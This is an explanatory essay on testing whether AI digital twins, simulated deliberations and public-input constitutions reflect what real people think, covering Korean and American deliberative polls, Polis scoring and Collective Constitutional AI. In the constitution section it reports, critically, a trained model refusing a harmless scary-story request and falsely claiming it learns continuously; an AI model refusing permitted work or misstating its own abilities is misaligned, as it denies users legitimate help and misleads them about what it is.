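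The agents in the Brazilian study would almost certainly fail. They were 76.7% accurate, so Maria would expect to find about 14 errors in 60 votes, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in eight million.

The 5% limit applies only to the mix of decisions Maria sampled from. If six of the 60 votes concerned abortion, her agreement with the twin on those six shows only that its error rate on abortion is below 39%. If abortion matters most to her, she needs a separate sample of votes on it. The limit also covers only this year's votes by this year's model. Next year Maria may have changed her mind, and a new model may vote differently.

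Suspending the twin after a single error would be too strict, because even a twin with a 1% error rate would fail 45% of the time. If Maria reviewed 200 votes, the company could allow up to four errors and still conclude that the error rate was below 5%. A twin with a 1% error rate would then pass about 95% of the time, but Maria would have more than three times as much to read.

Some disagreements between Maria and her twin occur because her own answers vary. If she gives a different answer one time in ten when someone repeats a question, a twin that always predicted her usual answer would still show about six errors in 60. The company should ask her some questions twice before it sets the limit.

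### Testing against repeated surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a test for groups instead of individuals. A model receives a demographic profile, such as young urban women in the United States, and the group's real answers to some questions, for example how many of them find an emotional bond with a pet acceptable. It then predicts what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a question it hasn't seen, perhaps about bonds with chatbots. The score depends on how close these percentages are to the real ones. The framework also tests whether the model adjusts its predictions when it gets new information about the group, and whether it predicts equally well for different groups.

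The real answers come from Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys and structured online discussions about AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, sessions last between 15 and 60 minutes, and every round repeats a core set of questions. Agnew, the organisation's research director, says rounds happen every two months. Researchers could therefore check a model's predictions against new human answers several times a year, the part of the update loop that the other experiments lack.

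The organisers can use the rounds to track groups, but not to check whether one person's twin stays accurate as that person changes. They would have to question the same people again to do that, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) only announced plans to introduce panels of repeat participants in 2026.

The human data also have gaps. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) lists seven rounds of 971 to 1,280 participants each. Men and women are almost equally represented, but about 66% of the sample's weight would have to move to other groups to match the world's population by country, gender and age combined. The seventh round had 1,022 participants from 65 countries, an average of about 16 per country. Even a random sample of 16 people has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a model could be off by 20 points for a typical country without anyone being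 able to tell.

The organisation says it has started using the framework on Weval, its platform for testing models, and hopes to publish a ranking. There seem to be no published results yet. There are no scores in its description of the framework, its review of 2025, or WAPOR's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, which announced a webinar for public opinion researchers in February 2026.

For individuals, the Collective Intelligence Project proposes a "Volitional Turing Test". An agent would pass if you couldn't tell its choices from those you would have made yourself. The organisation doesn't say how many choices the test would involve, on what subjects, or how often you could be wrong.

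A test that asks Maria to tell her digital twin's decisions from her own would be hard to run. If she remembers her recent decisions, she can pick out the twin's from memory, however good they are. If she doesn't, she may accept any choice that sounds like her. Someone torn between two replies could recognise either as her own, so a twin could pass and still choose the wrong one half the time. In a blind comparison, which is more demanding, Maria decides first without seeing the twin's choice, and the company counts how often the two agree.

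### When people defer to their twins

The same weakness affects the review step in the loop. Maria sees a choice that the company presents as hers, perhaps with a fluent explanation, and approving it takes less effort than thinking the question through. Agnew reports that 56.6% of Global Dialogues participants trusted AI chatbots, compared with 34.6% who trusted the companies behind them. In another Global Dialogues finding, 47% said that their conversations with chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs. Neither figure measures deference to a twin, but a reviewer who trusts chatbots and feels surer after talking to one may review its answers less critically.

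Suppose the twin is wrong on 10% of votes and Maria reviews 60 votes. If she objects to every wrong one, the chance that all 60 will pass her review is about 0.2%. If she objects to only one wrong vote in five, the chance is 30%. The company will then record her approval of the wrong votes as her opinion and refit the twin to it, so the next version will be more likely to repeat the mistakes.

The best remedy is again a blind comparison. Maria then has to decide all 60 questions herself, but that is still far fewer than 2,000. If it takes too long, the company can reverse a few of the twin's votes before showing them to her, after telling her that it may do so. If she accepts four out of ten reversed votes, she is catching about 60% of errors, so three objections to the real votes would suggest five mistakes. That estimate is probably still too low, because a reversed vote is easier to notice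 than a subtle mistake.

If the twin's explanation changes Maria's mind, the company should record her new opinion but not count the twin's vote as a correct prediction, because she didn't hold that opinion when the twin voted.

### People who stop updating

Some volunteers will review their twins every month, while others will never review them after the first interview. The people least willing to take part will have the most outdated twins, and those twins may have been inaccurate to begin with. In the mega-study behind *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, twins were less accurate for people with less education and income.

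Jia and colleagues found that their simulations worked about equally well for men and women, for different age groups and for people at different household stages. But within each of these groups, they gave priority to people who had answered more questions, so their results provide little evidence of how well the simulations work for people who seldom answer.

The company could let a twin expire if its owner hasn't reviewed it for a year. That would stop old opinions from counting as current ones, but it would also leave those people out of the results. Suppose 500 volunteers keep their twins up to date and 500 don't, and at first half of each group supports a reply. Over the year, support stays at 50% among the active volunteers but falls to 30% among the others, so true support across all 1,000 is 40%. The company would get 50% whether it kept the old twins or let them expire.

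Collecting information without asking people would reduce the burden on them, but it would favour those who leave the most data behind. A member of Congress makes public statements every week, while many people never write about politics at all. Gudiño and colleagues make a similar point about the text and video that developers need to build good twins. The company would do better to shorten the sessions, pay for people's time and try harder to reach a random sample of those who have stopped responding. In the example, answers from 100 of the 500 inactive volunteers would put support at about 30%, give or take 9 points, which is enough to show that their twins were out of date.

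## Simulated deliberation compared with real deliberation

The company could also divide its 1,000 personas into small groups, give each group a summary of the arguments about how the chatbot should answer the question on ending a pregnancy, and count the votes after three rounds of discussion. This would cost far less than a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of real people before and after a similar discussion.

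Matching an opinion survey wouldn't be enough to show that a simulated discussion is realistic. Suppose support for a reply starts at 50% among both the public and the personas. Real people hear from women who have faced the decision, and support rises to 60%. The personas' support also rises to 60%, but only because the model is biased towards that reply and shifts the personas towards it whatever anyone says. On the next question the bias may run the other way, and the company will get the wrong answer without warning.

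A simulated discussion therefore has to start from the population's views and then change them for the same reasons real people change theirs. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements in South Korea with six language models.

### Where the agents start

Jang and colleagues used 640 Korean personas, each with a short life story, spread evenly across sexes, age groups, levels of education and regions. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. With GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, the share choosing a position differed from the share in the human survey by an average of 31 percentage points. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points.

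The personas agreed with one another far more than real people did. All of them preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61% of people. On some of the original survey questions, which had eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

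The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where one group of people favoured a position more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. For example, personas aged 60 and over were less keen on tougher environmental penalties than those under 30, while in the human survey older people were slightly keener.

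The life stories didn't help more than four demographic facts did. The model's average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 points with only the four facts, and 31 points with the full story.

### Agents that never hear each other

Jang and colleagues put six agents in each discussion group, three on each side according to their own survey answers. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. It also answered the survey question privately before the discussion and after each round.

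The transcripts looked like good discussions. GPT-6-sol's agents replied to each other's points more often as the rounds went on, and the average number of distinct reasons per agent rose from 2.3 in the first turn to 4.1 by the end. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides.

The researchers then ran the same groups as sealed monologues, in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. Between 39% and 44% of agents still changed sides, and the groups' final splits were nearly the same as after discussion. On housing support, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured easier loans after discussion, compared with 5.55 after monologues. For five of the six models, the average difference across questions was less than half an agent per group.

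Hearing the other agents had some effect. In individual groups, the outcomes of a discussion and a monologue differed more than the outcomes of two monologues did. For GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent, and most of it came from the one question on which its personas had been divided at the start. But a group's starting opinions mattered surprisingly little. On six of the seven questions that the researchers could test this way, GPT-6-sol groups reached similar outcomes whether all six agents had started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. Some groups finished with a majority for a position that none of their members had held at the start.

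Prompt wording mattered much more. When the researchers added one line reminding each agent which side it supported, the share of agents that changed sides fell from 40–50% to 0–27%, depending on the model. The person who writes the prompt can therefore make the simulated public look open-minded or stubborn.

A company couldn't spot the problem by reading the transcripts. Two other language models scored the monologues at least as high as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored about as well as the others, or better. These scores are rough, since two human annotators often disagreed with the models and with each other, but they provide no evidence that agents in a high-scoring transcript influenced one another.

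### The Shin-Kori reactors

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had received presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion session.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. They gave each agent its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then discussed the issue in groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, excluding the undecided.

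| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After monologues instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

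The agents' support for resuming construction started between 29% and 89%. Information raised support slightly among real people but lowered it in five of the six models. After the discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, although GPT-4.1-mini's was very narrow, while the real panel recommended resuming it. A prediction that the panel would end where it started would have been off by about 2 points, compared with 10 to 29 points for the six simulations.

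The main effect of the process on the real panel was that a third of its members made up their minds, which the stable figures don't show. The undecided share fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% by the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the agents could also say they were undecided, GPT-4.1-mini came fairly close to this pattern, with its undecided share falling from 37% to 9%. The other models started with between 11% and 67% undecided, and one still had 27% at the end.

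Where the share in favour differed by more than 5 points between two groups of real people in the first survey, such as supporters of different parties, the simulated groups usually differed in the same direction (in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons). But the agents' figures for each group were off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

Telling the agents how their real counterparts had answered the first survey brought the final results closer to the panel's, mainly because the agents adopted their counterparts' positions. When an agent's own view after reading the summaries differed from its counterpart's first answer, the agent ended up with the counterpart's position at least 88% of the time. The company would therefore have to survey people to get this improvement.

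The researchers also gave each agent an argument against its current view and varied only the argument's stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents gave less weight to a fellow participant's argument than to the same argument without a source. Real people may also trust strangers less than experts, and the study has no human figures for comparison, but an agent that mostly follows its own last statement will learn little from a discussion.

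### Could memory or the setup explain the mismatch?

When Jang and colleagues asked the models directly, all six knew that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. To see whether this knowledge affected the results, they reran the test with a fictional name for the plant. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%. Memory of the real outcome therefore doesn't explain why the agents differed from the real panel, and the real name may have kept some of them closer to it. A model could still have recognised the case, because the summaries contained the real construction costs and mentioned a real earthquake.

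The difference in setup is a more serious concern. The agents read summaries of only about 340 Korean characters each and had three short rounds of discussion, while the real panel had three days with expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions and moderators. People might also have changed their minds differently if they had read two paragraphs and exchanged a few messages. The shorter deliberation can't explain why the agents' opinions were wrong before they had read anything, but five facts about a person may be too few to predict an opinion on nuclear power. Digital twins with long records might start with opinions closer to the panel's.

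Jang and colleagues also couldn't track individuals across the surveys, because the organisers didn't release individual answers from the later ones. The real panel's 59% could include many people who switched sides in opposite directions. This was a single poll, on a subject about which the models may have unusually strong leanings.

### Information that moves people and personas differently

A second deliberative poll gives similar results with other models. America in One Room brought together 526 American voters in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built a persona for each participant from 13 demographic facts and gave the personas balanced briefing materials. They compared how people's and personas' answers changed on five questions about the opposing party, such as whether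 its supporters think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, people became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as people did. DeepSeek V3's personas hardly changed.

Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's and Gemini's personas both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in the people who had attended the real event. So the political content must have caused GPT-5.1's increase in hostility. But the result also means that personas may change their answers after reading almost anything, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't be trusted. A fairer measure of the briefing's effect is the difference between its results and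 those of the unrelated articles. By that measure, the briefing lowered hostility among Gemini's personas by 0.61 points, about three times the human change, compared with six or seven times in the before-and-after comparison.

The people in America in One Room had also discussed the issues in small groups and questioned experts, while the personas in the main test only read. When Wali and Tayyab added a discussion between agents, GPT-5.1's increase in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, but Gemini's change grew to 18 times the human change.

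### What a deliberative poll can say about reflective views

Deliberative polls provide a check on simulated discussions, and they also come a little closer than ordinary surveys to the idealized views that extrapolated volition refers to, because the participants have heard the main arguments and talked to people who disagree. A developer who claims that a model can infer what the public would want on reflection should at least be able to use it to predict the result of such a poll.

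By this standard, the Shin-Kori agents failed. Any of the six simulations would have led the South Korean government to expect that citizens who learned more would want to halt construction. The simplest explanation is that the agents drifted towards positions the models already favoured. They had read only two paragraphs each, and they reached much the same result without hearing anyone else. This weakens the argument that they had reflected further than the panel and reached the view that people would eventually hold.

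The test would be fairer if the developer recorded the model's prediction before a new poll took place, so that the model couldn't know the result. The model could also predict the panel's conclusions directly instead of simulating every participant. The prediction should cover which participants change their minds and what they hear beforehand, because a model could get the final percentage right by luck, particularly when the percentage barely changes.

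*DeliberationBench* (2026) already uses deliberative polls as a standard, but for assessing how conversations with language models change real people's opinions. It compares opinion changes on 65 policy questions after these conversations with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. The conversations left people's opinions slightly more spread out than before, while the polls had brought them closer together. Whether such a difference is a fault in the chatbot depends on how far we trust the poll, whose organisers choose the briefing materials and give people only a few days to reconsider their views.

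### Replaying real groups

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, avoided the problem of wrong starting opinions by giving each agent a real person's answer from before a group discussion. The answers came from records of 100 groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle. Each group saw four cards, each showing a letter or number, and had to decide which ones to turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, but most people get it wrong. Shao built one agent for each participant and let the agents discuss the puzzle.

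The agents reached agreement more often than people did. In the 45 groups where every human participant spoke, 51% of the human groups ended with everyone giving the same answer, compared with 85% for agents using a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Leaving out groups with silent members makes the comparison fairer, because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke.

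The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", nearly all the reasoning-mode groups still reached full agreement, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also ran the groups without letting agents see each other's messages, much like Jang and colleagues' sealed monologues. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the agents reading each other's messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, probably because the agents could solve the familiar puzzle on their own. Jang and colleagues' finding that agents hardly need each other to change their minds therefore doesn't hold for every model and task, and agents that do influence each other may do so too easily.

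In a small discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the simulated agents moved toward agreement too little rather than too much. Twenty students took part in five groups, some with experience of looking for a job and some without. The average opinions of the experienced and inexperienced students started far apart, and most of the gap had closed by the end. In two of the three versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did. In the third version, which reminded agents of their starting opinions on every turn, they closed about two thirds as much. With so few students and only one run of each version, this is only a hint that the error depends on the task. If it does, the company can't correct for it by assuming that simulated groups always agree too much.

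### Is the difference one of kind?

Flechtner (2026) goes further in *The Deliberative Deficit*, arguing that simulated democratic deliberation differs from real deliberation "not in fidelity but in kind", and that better models therefore would not make it a closer copy.

His evidence comes from 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. An automated measure of discussion quality gave the agents 2.94 out of 4 and people in a European deliberative poll 2.98. To find out whether the groups had also reasoned together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index. Each participant rates a list of considerations, such as "healthcare is a right", and ranks some policies. The index is

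DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |r(considerations) − r(policies)|

where n is the number of pairs of participants, and the two r's are the correlations between the pair's ratings and between their rankings. Suppose Maria's and Fred's ratings correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings at only 0.2. With just the two of them, the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If they discuss the policies and their rankings then correlate at 0.7, it rises to 0.8. They don't have to agree to score well. If both correlations were −0.5, the index would be 1, because their disagreement about policies would match their disagreement about what matters.

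In the human assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099. In the agent groups, it rose by 0.029 when the prompt explained how to deliberate well, and by less when it didn't. The agents started with only about a third of the diversity of opinion that people had. People's opinions moved closer together during the discussion, while the agents' opinions moved slightly further apart.

Most of these results are differences of degree. The low diversity is also partly due to the design, since most groups were five copies of one model with the same instructions and no randomness. Groups that mixed models from different developers were somewhat more diverse. Agents that start out nearly identical also have little room to move closer together.

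Flechtner tried to fix this in a pilot with 60 discussions. He sorted real participants into five clusters by the considerations they cared about and gave each agent the viewpoint of one cluster. Diversity rose above the human level, but the index didn't improve. Agreement about considerations rose nearly as much among the agents as it had among people. Agreement about policies, which had risen most among people, didn't rise among the agents. He takes this as a sign that agents fit their values to their policies, while people do the reverse.

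This is his best evidence for a difference in kind, but the prompts are another possible explanation. Flechtner instructed the agents to adopt their viewpoint "consistently" in both the survey and the discussion, and each viewpoint described which policies to support. The final survey also reminded them of their earlier answers. Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of an agent's position could almost completely stop it from changing sides, so Flechtner's agents may have kept their policy rankings because the prompts encouraged them to. The groups also weren't typical of the assemblies, because some clusters of only one or two people still got one of the five seats.

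Flechtner limits his claims to standard models with reasonable prompts, and leaves open whether different training could change the result. If it could, simulated and real deliberation don't differ in kind. There is also some evidence that agents can learn from each other through discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three agents made smaller errors after discussion than the average of their opening answers, in all four domains tested, although this depended on having different models in the group. Those tasks had answers that researchers could check, unlike questions about healthcare or abortion.

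The evidence supports the narrower claim that current simulations can produce a convincing discussion without the process that changes people's minds. One could still argue that simulated and real deliberation differ in kind because no citizen takes part in a simulated discussion, but no accuracy test could settle that argument.

### Finding arguments for people to consider

None of these results rules out using simulated discussions to collect arguments. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) proposes them as a cheap way to explore a debate before involving real participants. Jang and colleagues, whose agents gave varied reasons, usually for both sides, suggest something similar.

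For this purpose, the discussion doesn't have to change anyone's mind. In the groups where the prompt fixed each agent's position and no agent changed its position, agents gave about as many distinct reasons as in the freer discussions, and 85% to 87% of agents gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in the freer discussions. The company could assign agents the positions it wants to hear about.

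But nobody has shown that the simulated arguments cover those real people would raise. Jang and colleagues couldn't test this because their human data record opinions but not reasons. In the survey results, 99% of the GPT-6-sol personas put building dedicated homes among their top two priorities for housing young families, compared with 34% of people. Agents that give such similar answers may also overlook the same arguments.

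A proper test would compare the simulated arguments with those from real discussions of the same question. Suppose people in a deliberative poll raise 40 distinct considerations about the chatbot's reply, and the agents raise 28 of them (70%) plus 30 others. The simulation is a useful start if the missing 12 are scattered minor points, but if most of them come from women who have had an abortion, the company has missed the people it most needed to hear from. The extra 30 also need checking, since some may be good arguments that no participant thought of and others may be padding. The comparison would require recording and classifying what real people said, ideally including people who seldom speak up in a group.

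## Drafting an AI constitution with public input

The company could let real people propose the rules for its chatbot instead of simulating the public, and use a model only to apply them. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). About 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on them, the researchers turned the most widely accepted ones into a constitution, and Anthropic trained a model on it.

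Real people cast the votes, so nobody had to predict them. But several researchers and at least one model must interpret a rule such as "The AI should be kind" before a vote for it can change a chatbot's behaviour. Their interpretation can misrepresent what people meant, just as a simulation can misrepresent what people think, and in both cases only the people concerned can say whether it is wrong.

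### From 1,127 statements to 275

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because they relied on the survey company's demographic categories. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter probably gave the sample too many people interested in AI. The researchers assumed it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of a product don't read about it or discuss it.

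The participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The researchers wrote the first 21 statements themselves, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, because people in trials without examples had often been confused about what to propose. Huang and colleagues think these statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, since participants ended up with 275 to vote on. A comparison of the published lists suggests a larger effect. At least nine of the 21 reappear in the finished constitution, alone or merged with participants' statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's rules. All nine passed the same vote as the rest, and participants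 might have proposed similar rules anyway, but some of the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's came from the statements the researchers had taken from Anthropic's.

Moderation reduced the list to 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, and rewrote some unclear statements. They also removed demands that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This was a reasonable technical judgement, but it kept participants from voting on a demand the company might have met by other means.

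### How Polis measures consensus

Polis places people on a map according to their votes, so that people who vote alike are close together, and then divides them into groups. In this experiment it found two. For each statement, the researchers then calculated the group-aware consensus:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

There is one factor for each group, the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose group A has 600 members and group B has 400, and they vote on four statements about the question on ending a pregnancy.

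| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an opinion on abortion | 85% | 10% | 55% | 0.09 |
| Mention religious objections | 52% | 52% | 52% | 0.27 |
| Refer the user to a doctor | 100% | 70% | 88% | 0.70 |
| Don't judge the user | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |

Group B rejects giving an opinion, so that statement scores lower than mentioning religious objections, despite having a bare majority overall. The doctor statement and "Don't judge the user" have equal support overall, but only the second would have entered the real constitution, where the lowest accepted score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if about 85% of each group agree. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

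The size of a group doesn't matter, so a small group can block a statement that a large one wants. But this protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form a group. If people with disabilities agree with everyone else on most subjects, Polis will spread them across both groups, and their objection to one statement will hardly affect its score. The researchers didn't break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for anyone, so they can't say whether this happened.

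The average score across all statements was 0.64, and Huang and colleagues take this high agreement as a sign that public input could overcome partisan divides. Some of the agreement probably comes from how general the statements were, a problem Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Maria and Fred can both vote for respecting human autonomy and still disagree about what a chatbot should tell a pregnant 16-year-old. The scoring also filters out the most divisive questions. For example, the constitution leaves out the statements that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about both.

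### Turning statements into principles

To decide how many public statements to accept, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They expected training to work best on a constitution of similar length and density. This produced the cut-off of 0.723.

The cut-off was less precise than it looks. The 275 statements averaged about 139 votes each. If those votes came equally from both groups, a score near the cut-off had a margin of error of about 0.10. The median statement scored 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

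Next, the researchers merged similar statements so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had submitted it independently. Ten statements about objectivity and bias, for example, became four. But repetition can also show that people care about an idea. Anthropic's own constitution used the word "harmless" six times, so comparing the two constitutions partly means comparing a list with repetition to one without.

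Finally, they reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses, which the training method required. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the format turns absolute rules into comparisons. For example, one merged statement required the AI to "always identify itself as an AI immediately", but the final principle favours the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI, which could be one that does so only at the end.

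The public process produced 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints them beside the company's 58 and estimates that the two sets overlap by roughly 50% in concepts and values. The public's version gives more weight to objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and describes behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while most of the public principles appear to be the participants' own. Some of the public principles are hard to apply, since it isn't obvious, for example, which of two replies about a pregnancy shows "the least jealousy towards humans" or is "more convenient".

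### What the trained models did

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution using Constitutional AI. In this method, a model writes two responses to a prompt, a model judges which one fits a principle better, and further training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The training of the two models differed only in the constitution.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
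|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The models were equally capable, and human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, a lead of 22 points means that raters preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons, which Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. (Their table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but their text treats it as harmlessness.)

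The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information for a definite answer. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits the principle about people with disabilities, although the experiment can't show which principle caused which change.

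Public input didn't measurably change the model's political leaning. In American opinion surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often refused to give opinions. So a model that follows the public's rules can resemble the public less, if the public wants it not to give opinions.

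None of these tests measures whether a model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues instead offer examples, chosen to bring out differences, and two are troubling. One of the public model's principles was to choose the "least scary" response. The public model refused a request for a very scary story about death, while the other model told one. People who vote for an AI that isn't scary may be thinking of threats to humanity, and many would probably let it tell scary stories.

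Another principle favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn and improve continuously. The other model said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and didn't change afterwards. The principle apparently encouraged the public model to claim an ability it lacked, although several other principles required honesty.

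The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts, which the company's question about ending a pregnancy would also produce. The public principles favour presenting all sides, respecting autonomy, not judging the user and sending her to other sources. They don't include the rule against offering medical advice that appears in Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted on a similar rule about professional advice among the original 21 statements, but it isn't in the final list. The principles don't specify which consideration should come first, and no participant voted on that.

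### What participants could have checked

Nearly every decision after the vote could have gone back to the participants.

| Decision | Who made it | A possible check by participants |
|---|---|---|
| The first 21 statements | Researchers | Learn which statements came from the organisers |
| Which submissions to remove | Researchers | Review a random sample of removed statements |
| How many ideas to accept | Researchers | Choose between a shorter and a longer list |
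| How to merge and word them | Researchers | Vote on the 75 finished principles |
| What a principle means in a given case | Model | Judge pairs of responses |
| Which principle wins in a conflict | Model | Decide some typical conflicts |

The participants voted on the 21 opening statements, but Huang and colleagues report no later stage at which they took part and no vote to ratify the constitution. Paid workers recruited on another platform rated the finished models. The researchers tried to limit their own influence. For example, three of them merged statements independently and then settled their differences. This reduces the effect of personal quirks, but three people from similar backgrounds can still misread a statement in the same way.

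A ratification vote wouldn't have required much more than the original one, since voting on 75 principles is about twice the work each person had already done. Checking the model's behaviour matters more, because participants couldn't have foreseen from the words "least scary" that the model would refuse a request for a ghost story. If the researchers had shown 100 participants both models' answers and 80 had said they didn't want the refusal, the researchers could have reworded the principle and retrained the model. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour in future, to connect abstract principles to their results.

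### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that sets out how the company's models should act. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a test that started from people's judgements of model behaviour. It involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, explained the ranking and wrote criteria for a good response.

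OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% depends on the ranker as well as the Spec. OpenAI notes that another model might interpret the Spec differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this one. If that training biased the rankings towards what people generally like, the 80% would overstate how much people agree with the Spec itself.

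The company used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read every response if there are many more participants.

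OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority.

OpenAI lists as a limitation that it didn't show participants the final proposals. It writes that getting "the ground truth" would require asking people directly about each proposed change and its effects on the model. The validation regress recurs here even though OpenAI had surveyed real people, because the model that judged whether their explanations supported a change was predicting what they would say about a text they had never seen. OpenAI could have invited 100 of the 1,000 participants back to check those predictions.

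Huang's participants voted on rules without seeing how a model would apply them, while OpenAI's participants judged responses without seeing the rules that the company drew from their judgements. OpenAI also chose the prompts and generated the responses, and it intended three of the responses to cover realistic opinions about the best answer. Participants could describe an opinion missing from those three in their comments, but they could not rank it.

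The Collective Intelligence Project has since used public input to write tests instead of rules. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts on political bias in AI and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organisation reports over 70% consensus across political groups on what counts as bias. Developers can rerun such a test on every new model to check its behaviour directly. If a model does the grading, people still have to check the grades. The organisation has warned that language models are fragile and biased judges.

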